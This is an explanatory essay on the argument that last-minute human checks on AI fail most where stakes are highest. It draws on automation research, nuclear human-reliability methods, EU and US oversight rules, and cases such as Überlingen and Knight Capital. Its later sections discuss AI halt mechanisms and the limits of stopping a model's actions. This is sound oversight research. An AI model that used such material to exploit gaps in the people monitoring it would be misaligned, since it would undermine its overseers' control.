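# Why human oversight of AI is least reliable where the stakes are highest

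## What the claim says and where it comes from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an automated system, judge its outputs and can intervene when something goes wrong. European law and American military policy both require some form of it for systems whose mistakes could injure people or violate their rights. These rules follow the familiar reasoning that people should control a machine more tightly when its mistakes could do more harm, and that a person should make the final decision in matters of life and death.

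Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University who writes on business ethics and AI governance, disputed this in two short articles in 2026. In the one for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, he calls the intuition understandable and "in important respects, wrong". In traffic management, service delivery or routine policing, he writes, errors are visible, officials can revisit a decision and delay does little harm, so a human check can sometimes serve as a safeguard. In crisis response, decisions come faster and the information is patchier. Combat leaves the least time, and many of its decisions are irreversible. He argues that in combat, a person's late override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors.

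Writing for emergency planners, Santoro goes further in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* and argues that late human intervention is unreliable in routine city services too. His example is a police dispatch system that sends patrols disproportionately into minority neighbourhoods. Dispatchers who override single recommendations leave the training data and the measures of risk unchanged. He contrasts an "oversight paradigm", which assumes that errors will occur and someone must catch them, with a "guardrails paradigm", which aims to prevent them. He therefore makes two claims of different strength, that human checks get worse as the stakes rise and that they are poor everywhere. The first is the more interesting claim and the one that conflicts with policy.

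Santoro answers the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn by arguing that novelty hurts people too. If a situation defeats a model with extensive operational data behind it, one person under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. This reply is only half convincing, because people and models may fail on different cases. A soldier might see children beside a vehicle when a model working from a drone's feed does not detect them. Santoro's argument allows for this, since it concerns an operator who acts "with no more information than the system itself possesses". Both articles are essays that argue from constructed examples, such as a white van that may carry explosives, and report no data. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, mostly from four decades of research on how people work with automation.

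### The terms

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. This covers both the engineer who adjusts a system's parameters and the official who reverses a faulty decision afterwards. Santoro targets only the last-minute check, in which a person approves, vetoes or overrides one particular output just before it takes effect.

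Such a check can put a human in the loop, where nothing happens until a person approves, or on the loop, where the system acts unless a person stops it. When that person is overloaded, the first arrangement delays the action and the second lets it through. An upstream safeguard is a protection that designers, buyers or lawmakers put in place before anyone uses the system, such as testing, design limits or rules on who pays for harm.

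Regulators often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines control as operational activity, before or during use, that aims to prevent a failure. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. By these definitions, a person who approves each output exercises control, even if a statute calls it oversight. A person on the loop exercises oversight until they step in, and control after that.

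The distinction helps to explain why the common intuition is so strong. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, so catching the fraud the next day may be good enough, but nobody can reverse an air strike. Where harm is permanent, correcting it afterward loses most of its value and the protection has to come earlier. Santoro accepts this but disagrees with the common view about how much earlier. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), takes the conventional position that real-time oversight is the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. It also lists reasons why the person often fails to, and warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes. Manheim and Homewood argue more bluntly that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined output adds "a veneer of human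 oversight" to an automated process, and that a company that points to its human in the loop has yet to show that the arrangement works for the risk in question.

Showing that oversight works requires some idea of what an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, assume that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four conditions from this. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer lacks this if the stop button is broken or if everyone in the workplace ignores their objections. The second is epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can dull work such as watching a fleet of autonomous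 vehicles, because a normal person's mind will wander. The fourth is fitting intentions. An overseer of university admissions can have all the power and knowledge required and still be useless as a safeguard if they deliberately mark down applicants of colour.

An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, though each comes in degrees and the level required varies with the context. In this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a person who had no chance to know better was neither effective as an overseer nor morally responsible.

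Time pressure undermines these conditions. An overseer may not be able to understand a warning in a few seconds, and even one who does cannot press the button in time if the override is available only for an instant. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or miss what it did not flag despite contrary evidence, weakens the overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions. Sterz and colleagues call the research record mixed, cite cases in which operators caught the machine's errors, and do not conclude that oversight generally fails.

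### Bainbridge's ironies

The underlying idea is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control with some examples from aircraft cockpits, examines what happens to the human operator after engineers automate a plant. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" strictly, to mean circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

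Engineers who automate may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient. But engineers make errors too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems, although people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish. Engineers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

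Taking over is hard because skill decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be inexperienced at control, and may make the process swing around its target instead of settling it. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. In manual plants, they might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once after hours of watching has minimal information to act on. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than average.

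Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

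Bainbridge described a more serious irony, that the person monitoring the computer has an impossible task. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, takes more dimensions into account and applies the criteria more accurately. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate for the task, the operator has no sound basis for judging what is acceptable.

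Her practical advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. An operator can shut down a process by hand if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. When failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised water reactor, she held that only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

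That comes close to Santoro's position, but Bainbridge never argued that high stakes themselves weaken a human check. The causes she named are speed, the rarity of failures and lack of practice, which would have the same effect in a plant where little was at risk. She also wanted to keep the operator, and recommended alarms, simulator training and regular periods of hands-on control. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, and observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure. Her remark about designers' errors is also a problem for Santoro, because moving the safeguard upstream means depending more heavily on the designers.

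### What law and policy require

Lawmakers have largely followed the common intuition, though rarely without qualification. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum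 where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The drafters knew about the weakness of such checks. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Being aware of the bias also does not give a hurried reviewer more time. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so as written, oversight is partly a residual safeguard. These duties do not yet apply, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

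Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, instead gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The researcher Ben Green found a pattern of calls to limit solely automated decisions across 41 policy documents, and Sterz and colleagues cite Article 22 as an example. Because the right covers only solely automated decisions, an organisation has a reason to add a human reviewer even if the reviewer can't change anything. The EDPS briefing offers no legal interpretation, but it rejects the assumption that a human supervisor makes a decision non-automated. It says the process is in effect automatic if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

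American weapons policy is looser than its reputation, because it does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the Pentagon kept this wording when it reissued the directive that year. The directive's glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, which corresponds to a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person on the loop can stop.

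The Department of Defense generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks and engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles. So where time is shortest, the department already lets the machine act first and restricts in advance what it may shoot at. Santoro regards his proposal as consistent with the directive. He adds that in practice the directive has reinforced a habit of defaulting to human override at the point of action, though he gives no examples.

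Congress may now make the phrase law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote it into the draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The draft would require human operators to supervise the systems and have a way to intervene or terminate. It would also require testing criteria and a repository for incident data, so it combines last-minute checks with safeguards earlier in the process. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that aims to keep authority over lethal force with humans. Some soldiers defend the intuition too. Ray Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), published by the same institute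 as Santoro, argues for human judgment and opens with his Ranger platoon's twenty-seven-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009.

### The argument in six premises

Santoro does not lay out his case formally. With some help from the research on automation, it comes to six numbered premises, of which 4 and 6 are conclusions from the ones before them:

1. A last-minute check works only if the person notices the error, judges it rightly and acts in time.
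2. High-stakes settings tend to bring short time, excess information and rare errors.
3. Each of these lowers the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the human check stops in time.
4. So the check is weakest where errors cost most.
5. Upstream safeguards do not depend on those conditions.
6. So they should be the primary safeguard.

It follows from Premise 1 that a person's catch rate is *c* = *n* × *j* × *t*, where *n* is the fraction of the machine's errors the person notices, *j* is the fraction of those they judge correctly, and *t* is the fraction of correctly judged errors they act on in time. As a hypothetical example, someone who manages 80 per cent at every stage stops about 51 per cent of errors. If time pressure cuts *t* to 20 per cent, the catch rate drops to about 13 per cent, and better attention or judgment cannot raise it above 20 per cent. The formula leaves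 out false overrides, in which a person rejects a correct output. A full account must weigh these against the errors caught.

Premise 2 describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. A judge who consults a reoffending score, or an official who reviews a welfare claim, makes a serious decision without having to make it in seconds. High stakes may also make overseers more attentive. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must justify their conduct may try harder to inform themselves, although a duty to file a report after every override could equally discourage overriding. The argument therefore applies only under the conditions it names, and high stakes are a rough guide to where those conditions hold.

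Premise 5 is well supported on time, since a test team can spend weeks on a case that an operator would have had seconds to judge. It is less well supported on rarity, because a failure too rare for operators to learn to recognise is also hard to provoke in testing. The EDPS warns that automated systems encounter situations their developers did not foresee, and gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. Operators' low catch rate does not show that testing and design would have stopped the same errors, so the step to premise 6 requires a comparison of the two.

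Santoro's conclusion is also narrower than the headline claim. He rejects the individual override only "as the primary safeguard against error", and would still have people set the system's parameters beforehand and watch its performance in operation for signs that it is failing as a whole. A reader could accept all six premises and still want a last-minute check as a second line of defence.

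## Too little time to act

An overseer who notices an error and judges it correctly still fails if the machine's action takes effect before they can intervene. This is easiest to see in a single urgent event, with one warning, one responsible person and a deadline. Nuclear engineers have studied such events since the 1980s, because a reactor fault can become dangerous while the crew is still working out what the alarms mean. Their methods give a rough estimate of how quickly a human check becomes less useful as the time available shrinks.

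### Where the time goes

The available time runs from the start of the trouble to the point when nobody can prevent the harm. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides it into the time before any cue reaches the operator, the time the operator needs to diagnose the problem and choose a response, the time needed to carry the response out, and any margin left over. *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that makes a similar division by mental task, into detection, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork.

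Delays in detecting a mistake and stopping the system reduce the time an overseer has to think. Suppose a system's mistake will do harm in 60 seconds, the first visible sign takes 20 seconds to appear, and stopping the system takes 10. The overseer has 30 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do. If a faster system would do harm in 40 seconds, but the sign and the stopping procedure take as long as before, the overseer has only 10 seconds. Shortening the total time by a third has reduced the thinking time by two thirds. A designer can recover some of this time without requiring anyone to think faster, by making the sign appear sooner or the stop button quicker to use.

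### The chance of responding too late

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people fail at a task. One of its early methods, Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR), estimates the chance that operators have not responded by the deadline. G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed it in 1984 from data on crews in nuclear simulators. The main input is *r*, the available time divided by the median response time, which is the time within which half of all crews would have responded. The chance of no response is then

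*P* = exp{−[(*r* − *γ*) / *η*]ᵝ}

where *γ* sets the earliest point at which anyone responds, *η* sets how widely response times spread out after that, and *β* sets the shape of the curve. Below *γ* the chance of no response is 100 per cent.

The three constants depend on the kind of task, and for this the method borrows a classification from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. He and Söffker (2023), in *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model*, explain the categories. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic after much repetition, and needs no conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises the situation and follows a remembered or written procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour is what remains when the situation is unfamiliar and no procedure fits, so the operator has to reason towards a solution. With the published constants, the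 formula gives these chances of no response:

| Kind of task | *γ* | *η* | *β* | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised (skill-based) | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 50% | 12% | 3.1% |
| Unfamiliar (knowledge-based) | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 50% | 19% | 8.1% |

The first column of results is the same for every task because half of all crews need longer than the median. Extra time helps much more with practised tasks than with unfamiliar ones. When crews have three times the median time, about one in 3,000 practised responses comes too late, compared with one in twelve responses to unfamiliar problems.

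Bainbridge observed that designers tend to leave people the tasks they could not automate, so an overseer who has to recognise that an AI system is wrong will often be in the bottom row.

In a standard example, a reactor's automatic shutdown has failed and the crew has 79 seconds to shut it down by hand. *Handling Uncertainty in Human Cognitive Reliability Method for Safety Assessment* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2022) allows 10 seconds to find the signal, 15 to diagnose the fault and a negligible time to act. Adding 28 per cent for the stress of a potential emergency raises the median response time from 25 to 32 seconds. The time available is about 2.5 times that median (*r* ≈ 2.5), which gives a well-drilled crew a 0.3 per cent chance of responding too late. With half the time, the chance would be 25 per cent.

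That steep rise supports Santoro's claim that having little time lowers the catch rate, but only where the available time is at most a few times what people need. Lack of time doesn't explain weak checks on slower decisions, such as reviews of welfare claims.

### How soft the numbers are

HCR measures only whether a crew responds in time, so it counts a crew that misreads an alarm and promptly presses the wrong button as having responded. It also applies the same curves to crews that never notice a signal and crews that notice it but react slowly, although these are different failures and may not follow the same pattern.

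The result also depends heavily on how the analyst classifies the task. If the manual shutdown is rule-based, the 0.3 per cent becomes 6 per cent, and if it is unfamiliar, 13 per cent. Su and colleagues call this classification highly subjective. They propose combining the judgments of several analysts and giving less weight to those who are less confident. In the shutdown example, the combined judgment put about 85 per cent of the weight on skill-based behaviour and most of the rest on rule-based. Combining judgments makes the result depend less on one expert's opinion, but it does not check the result against real crews. He and Söffker conclude that the error rates of the three categories overlap, which makes any sharp boundary doubtful. In a study of how analysts work, Kohlhepp (2005) counted thirteen areas that call for interpretation and judgment, including the type of task and the information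 on timing.

Sträter (2000), in *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, also describes the data for such assessments as incomplete and inadequately validated. But when he compared evidence from 165 real events with 79 entries in THERP, an older handbook method, the two agreed well overall, though some deviations were large enough to matter for risk calculations. Jung, Kim and Park (2024) note in *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability* that analysts still widely use THERP's curve relating time to diagnosis errors, which rests on expert judgment from more than four decades ago.

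Newer methods give somewhat different answers. *InSight-R* (2025), a study of nuclear control interfaces, follows NRC guidance that treats control-room task times as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Under that guidance, one attempt in twenty takes longer than about 1.6 times the median. The HCR constants put that share at 8 per cent for practised tasks, 21 per cent for rule-based ones and 28 per cent for unfamiliar ones. In *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) object that traditional worksheet methods do not readily capture how long tasks take or how much people vary, and instead fit time distributions to simulator data from students and professional operators. All these figures come from nuclear control rooms, where crews train for the events in question, and applying them to a drone operator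 or a police dispatcher would be guesswork.

Other methods don't use response curves, but multiply a basic error rate by factors for working conditions. The NRC's SPAR-H method uses basic rates of 1 per cent for diagnosing a problem and 0.1 per cent for carrying out an action. Falcone, De Felice and colleagues list its multipliers for time in *An Experimental Study on Developing a Cognitive Model for Human Reliability Analysis*. If the time is inadequate, the method treats failure as certain. If people have more than five times as long as they need, the error rate falls to a tenth, and with more than fifty times as long, to a hundredth. SPAR-H also multiplies the error rate by ten when time is barely adequate, which raises the diagnosis error from 1 to 10 per cent.

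Time pressure is rarely the only difficulty in high-stakes settings. SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by 5 for extreme stress and by 5 again for a highly complex task. Combined with barely adequate time, these make a factor of 250, which would turn a basic rate of 1 per cent into an impossible 250 per cent. The method therefore uses a corrected rate of *bm* / [*b*(*m* − 1) + 1], where *b* is the basic rate and *m* is the combined factor. The corrected rate here is 72 per cent.

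HEART, a British method from the 1980s, multiplies the estimated error rate by up to 11 when people lack time to detect and correct errors. Only unfamiliarity with the situation has a larger multiplier, at up to 17. The analyst decides how much of the increase applies. Applying half of it gives a factor of 6, which raises the error rate for a routine task from 2 per cent to 12 per cent. The exact multipliers are closer to expert convention than to measurement.

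### Whether hurry makes people defer

A person who responds in time may still respond badly. Hurry can make their own judgment less accurate and make them rely more on the machine's advice. These effects are easy to confuse but have different consequences. If the machine is more accurate than a hurried person, relying on it will improve the average decision, but it will also let through more of the machine's errors, which the overseer is there to catch.

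*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested both effects on 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a figure that laboratories need for interpreting genetic tests. They first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with help from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

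Without the AI, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points under the countdown. The evidence for this increase is weak, because the difference only just passed a one-sided test and an analysis of all four conditions found no significant effect of time pressure. With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Hurried experts with the AI therefore had a smaller average error than unhurried experts without it.

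Deference to the AI also rose under the countdown, with average reliance going from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. The increase was statistically significant. However, the measure compares how far the second estimate moved from the first with how far it remained from the AI's figure, and ignores the direction of the movement. A hasty second guess that lands far from the first for reasons unrelated to the AI can therefore raise the score. Another analysis by Rosbach and colleagues, which accounts for direction, also gave the AI's figure more weight under the countdown (0.48, against 0.41 without it). They fitted that model separately for each condition and did not test the difference between them.

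More reliance did not lead to more reversals of correct judgments. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 per cent each. Those totals include all the estimates on which the AI was right, so the rate was higher among cases where bad advice could overturn a good judgment. The errors in these reversals averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Experts also followed the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct one 29 times, fewer than the 38 times they did the reverse, even though the AI reduced their average error.

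Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied on it more, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search each X-ray image of luggage. When the automated advice came before participants inspected the image themselves, the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid, but when the advice came afterwards, it reduced performance only for those working without the aid. In both experiments, people and automation together mostly did worse than the automation would have done alone.

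Studies of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, are split in the same way. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which people predicting students' performance with AI adjusted less from the AI's suggestion when under time pressure. They also cite one on consumer prices in which time pressure made no significant difference. The task probably matters, because following advice saves time when checking it is slow, but reading the advice also takes time. Someone with four seconds to look at an image may prefer to spend them on the image.

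The evidence that hurry makes people defer is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them late or less accurate. Santoro's argument requires only one of these effects to lower the catch rate. None of the experiments tested people who could veto a dangerous action, and a ten-second countdown in an online study is mild pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that in practice the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases rather than from a clock.

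### Designs that do not wait for a person

Industries that faced fast accidents long before modern AI have mostly stopped relying on quick human decisions. Nuclear regulators expect safety systems to manage the start of an accident, often the first 30 minutes, without help from operators. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), expects safety systems to start automatically for fast faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes, and then work without human intervention. The 30-minute figure is a convention with a generous margin. Some designs allow much longer, such as Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which is designed to keep its core cool for 72 hours after an accident with no operator action.

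Under the British principles, staff should be able to start a safety system by hand but not to cancel one that is acting correctly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. The emergency cooling correctly started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and cut the cooling back within minutes. Part of the core melted. A rule that gives people more power to override a machine within seconds also gives them more power to do so by mistake.

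The manual shutdown in the HCR example fits this design, because the crew needs to act only if the automatic shutdown has already failed, and then has 79 seconds to do so. Even a mediocre human check is worth having as a backup. If the automatic system fails once in 10,000 demands and the crew then fails once in ten, both fail once in 100,000 demands, provided the two failures are independent. The crew also gets a signal that the automatic system has failed. But when an AI system misidentifies a target or a patient, its output usually looks like any other, and the time to respond can run out before anyone notices the error.

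Aviation had to decide what pilots should do when a person and a machine give them opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates their escape, so that one climbs while the other descends. The air traffic controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had degraded his warning system. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before impact and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

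German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them the opposite, so they don't have to choose between two authorities while the aircraft converge. Pilots generally still fly the manoeuvre themselves, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that they will begin within about five seconds. In Rasmussen's terms, the rule turns an unfamiliar problem into a practised response, the kind of task people do best when time is short.

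The rule also depends on TCAS being reliable at a narrow task, with cooperative aircraft and a small set of possible commands. Nobody has shown that a system for judging whether a van contains explosives is as reliable. Without that evidence, a rule that gives the machine priority would remove a weak check without replacing it.

Financial markets can pause events in an emergency, which pilots and reactor crews cannot do. For most of the trading day, US stock exchanges suspend trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close for the day. The exchanges used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A machine triggers the halt at a threshold that people chose in advance, and people get time to think once it has begun.

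Much shorter pauses can help too. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. US regulators reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices then stabilised and began to recover. Five seconds is too short for people to deliberate much, so the pause presumably helped by interrupting trading programs' reactions to one another.

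A badly chosen threshold can do harm. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had twice closed the market for the day and traders had apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. Pausing also works only where it is safe to wait. Closing a stock exchange is inconvenient, but aircraft on a collision course cannot stop. A human in the loop can work well where a pause is safe, because the delay does little harm.

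Suppose that an AI developer builds a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In the timeline that nuclear engineers use, those 35 seconds are the time needed to carry out an action. Before giving the order, someone must see a sign of trouble, understand that it is serious and decide that it justifies stopping the work. If that takes an hour, cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to 5 makes almost no difference. If an automatic monitor gives the order, the sequence can be much faster, but the protection then depends on the monitor and on the people who decided beforehand what it should react to.

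The trading firm Knight Capital had the power to stop its own trading system on 1 August 2012, when faulty software began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to find the fault while the system kept running, and one attempted fix made the problem worse. The firm lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes.

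Stopping an AI job also does not undo what the model has already done. Messages it has sent and files it has copied to other machines remain. Running a model without live internet access limits the damage it can do before anyone notices a problem.

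## Too much information and too few errors to find

Reviewers of AI output often face a slower version of the problem at Knight Capital, where nothing marked the warnings as urgent. They have to find the few errors in a long stream of outputs that are almost all correct, and they can miss most of those errors even with no deadline. Fatigue is part of the reason, but even a tireless reviewer would have a good reason to object less and less often.

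### Why a good reviewer learns to object less

Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1950s, describes a reviewer by two properties, sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer's suspicion separates wrong outputs from correct ones, and it depends on skill and on the information available. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The criterion is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer objects. A reviewer who objects more readily catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. Only greater sensitivity can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other.

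Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 outputs, and a skilled reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors and objects to only 2 per cent of the correct outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches 80 of them. But the reviewer also objects to 1,998 of the 99,900 correct outputs, so only one objection in 26 is right. If the machine erred once in 100 outputs, more than a quarter of the same reviewer's objections would be right.

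A reviewer whose objections are wrong 25 times out of 26 will probably start to object less, and colleagues who have to deal with the objections will encourage this. The table shows what happens to the 100 errors if the reviewer becomes more reluctant to object but no better or worse at telling errors from correct work. It uses the textbook assumption that the reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for errors and one for correct work.

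| Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught, out of 100 | False overrides | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 63 | 500 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 42 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 10 | 67% |

By the time most objections are right, the reviewer is missing about four errors in five.

Whether holding back is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In this example, rejecting 2 per cent of correct outputs is the best policy if a missed error does about 170 times as much harm as a false override. If it does only nine times as much, the reviewer does best to catch 42 errors and let 58 through. High stakes therefore justify many false overrides. But the reviewer usually faces the delays and complaints that false overrides cause, while other people suffer most of the harm from missed errors.

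### Rare targets and long watches

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity by asking volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, rather like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe's group found that rarity mainly shifted people's criterion for reporting a target, so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms.

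In some of these misses, people may have pressed "no" by mistake. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had got used to pressing "no". Wolfe's group later showed that the effect persisted with harder targets even when people could correct their answers.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect on radiologists'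 accuracy when the share of abnormal cases varied between 2 and 28 per cent. The two results are compatible, because Gur measured how well radiologists could distinguish abnormal cases from normal ones, which can stay the same even if they require more evidence before reporting an abnormality.

Detection can also get worse during a shift. In the experiments by Norman Mackworth that Bainbridge relied on, volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each half-hour after that.

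Real work does not always show this decline. In a trial covering almost 1.2 million women in England, published in 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had the two readers of each batch of mammograms go through it in different orders, so that they would not both be tired for the same cases. Readers found cancer at almost the same rate, in 0.88 per cent of women with different orders and 0.87 per cent with the same order, and detection did not fall as a reader worked through a batch. The readers set their own pace and had to make a decision about every image, while Mackworth's volunteers could only wait for the pointer. A person who judges each AI output in turn is more like the mammogram readers, but someone who watches an autonomous system in case it goes wrong is more like Mackworth's volunteers.

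### Hospital alerts

Hospital prescribing software reverses the usual pattern, because its warnings are often unhelpful and staff get used to dismissing them. A 2020 review by Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of drug alerts across studies. The studies judged between 29 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate.

A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that doctors are careless. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors overrode 53 per cent. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be justified. In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82 per cent of overrides appropriate, but patients came to harm about six times as often after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones.

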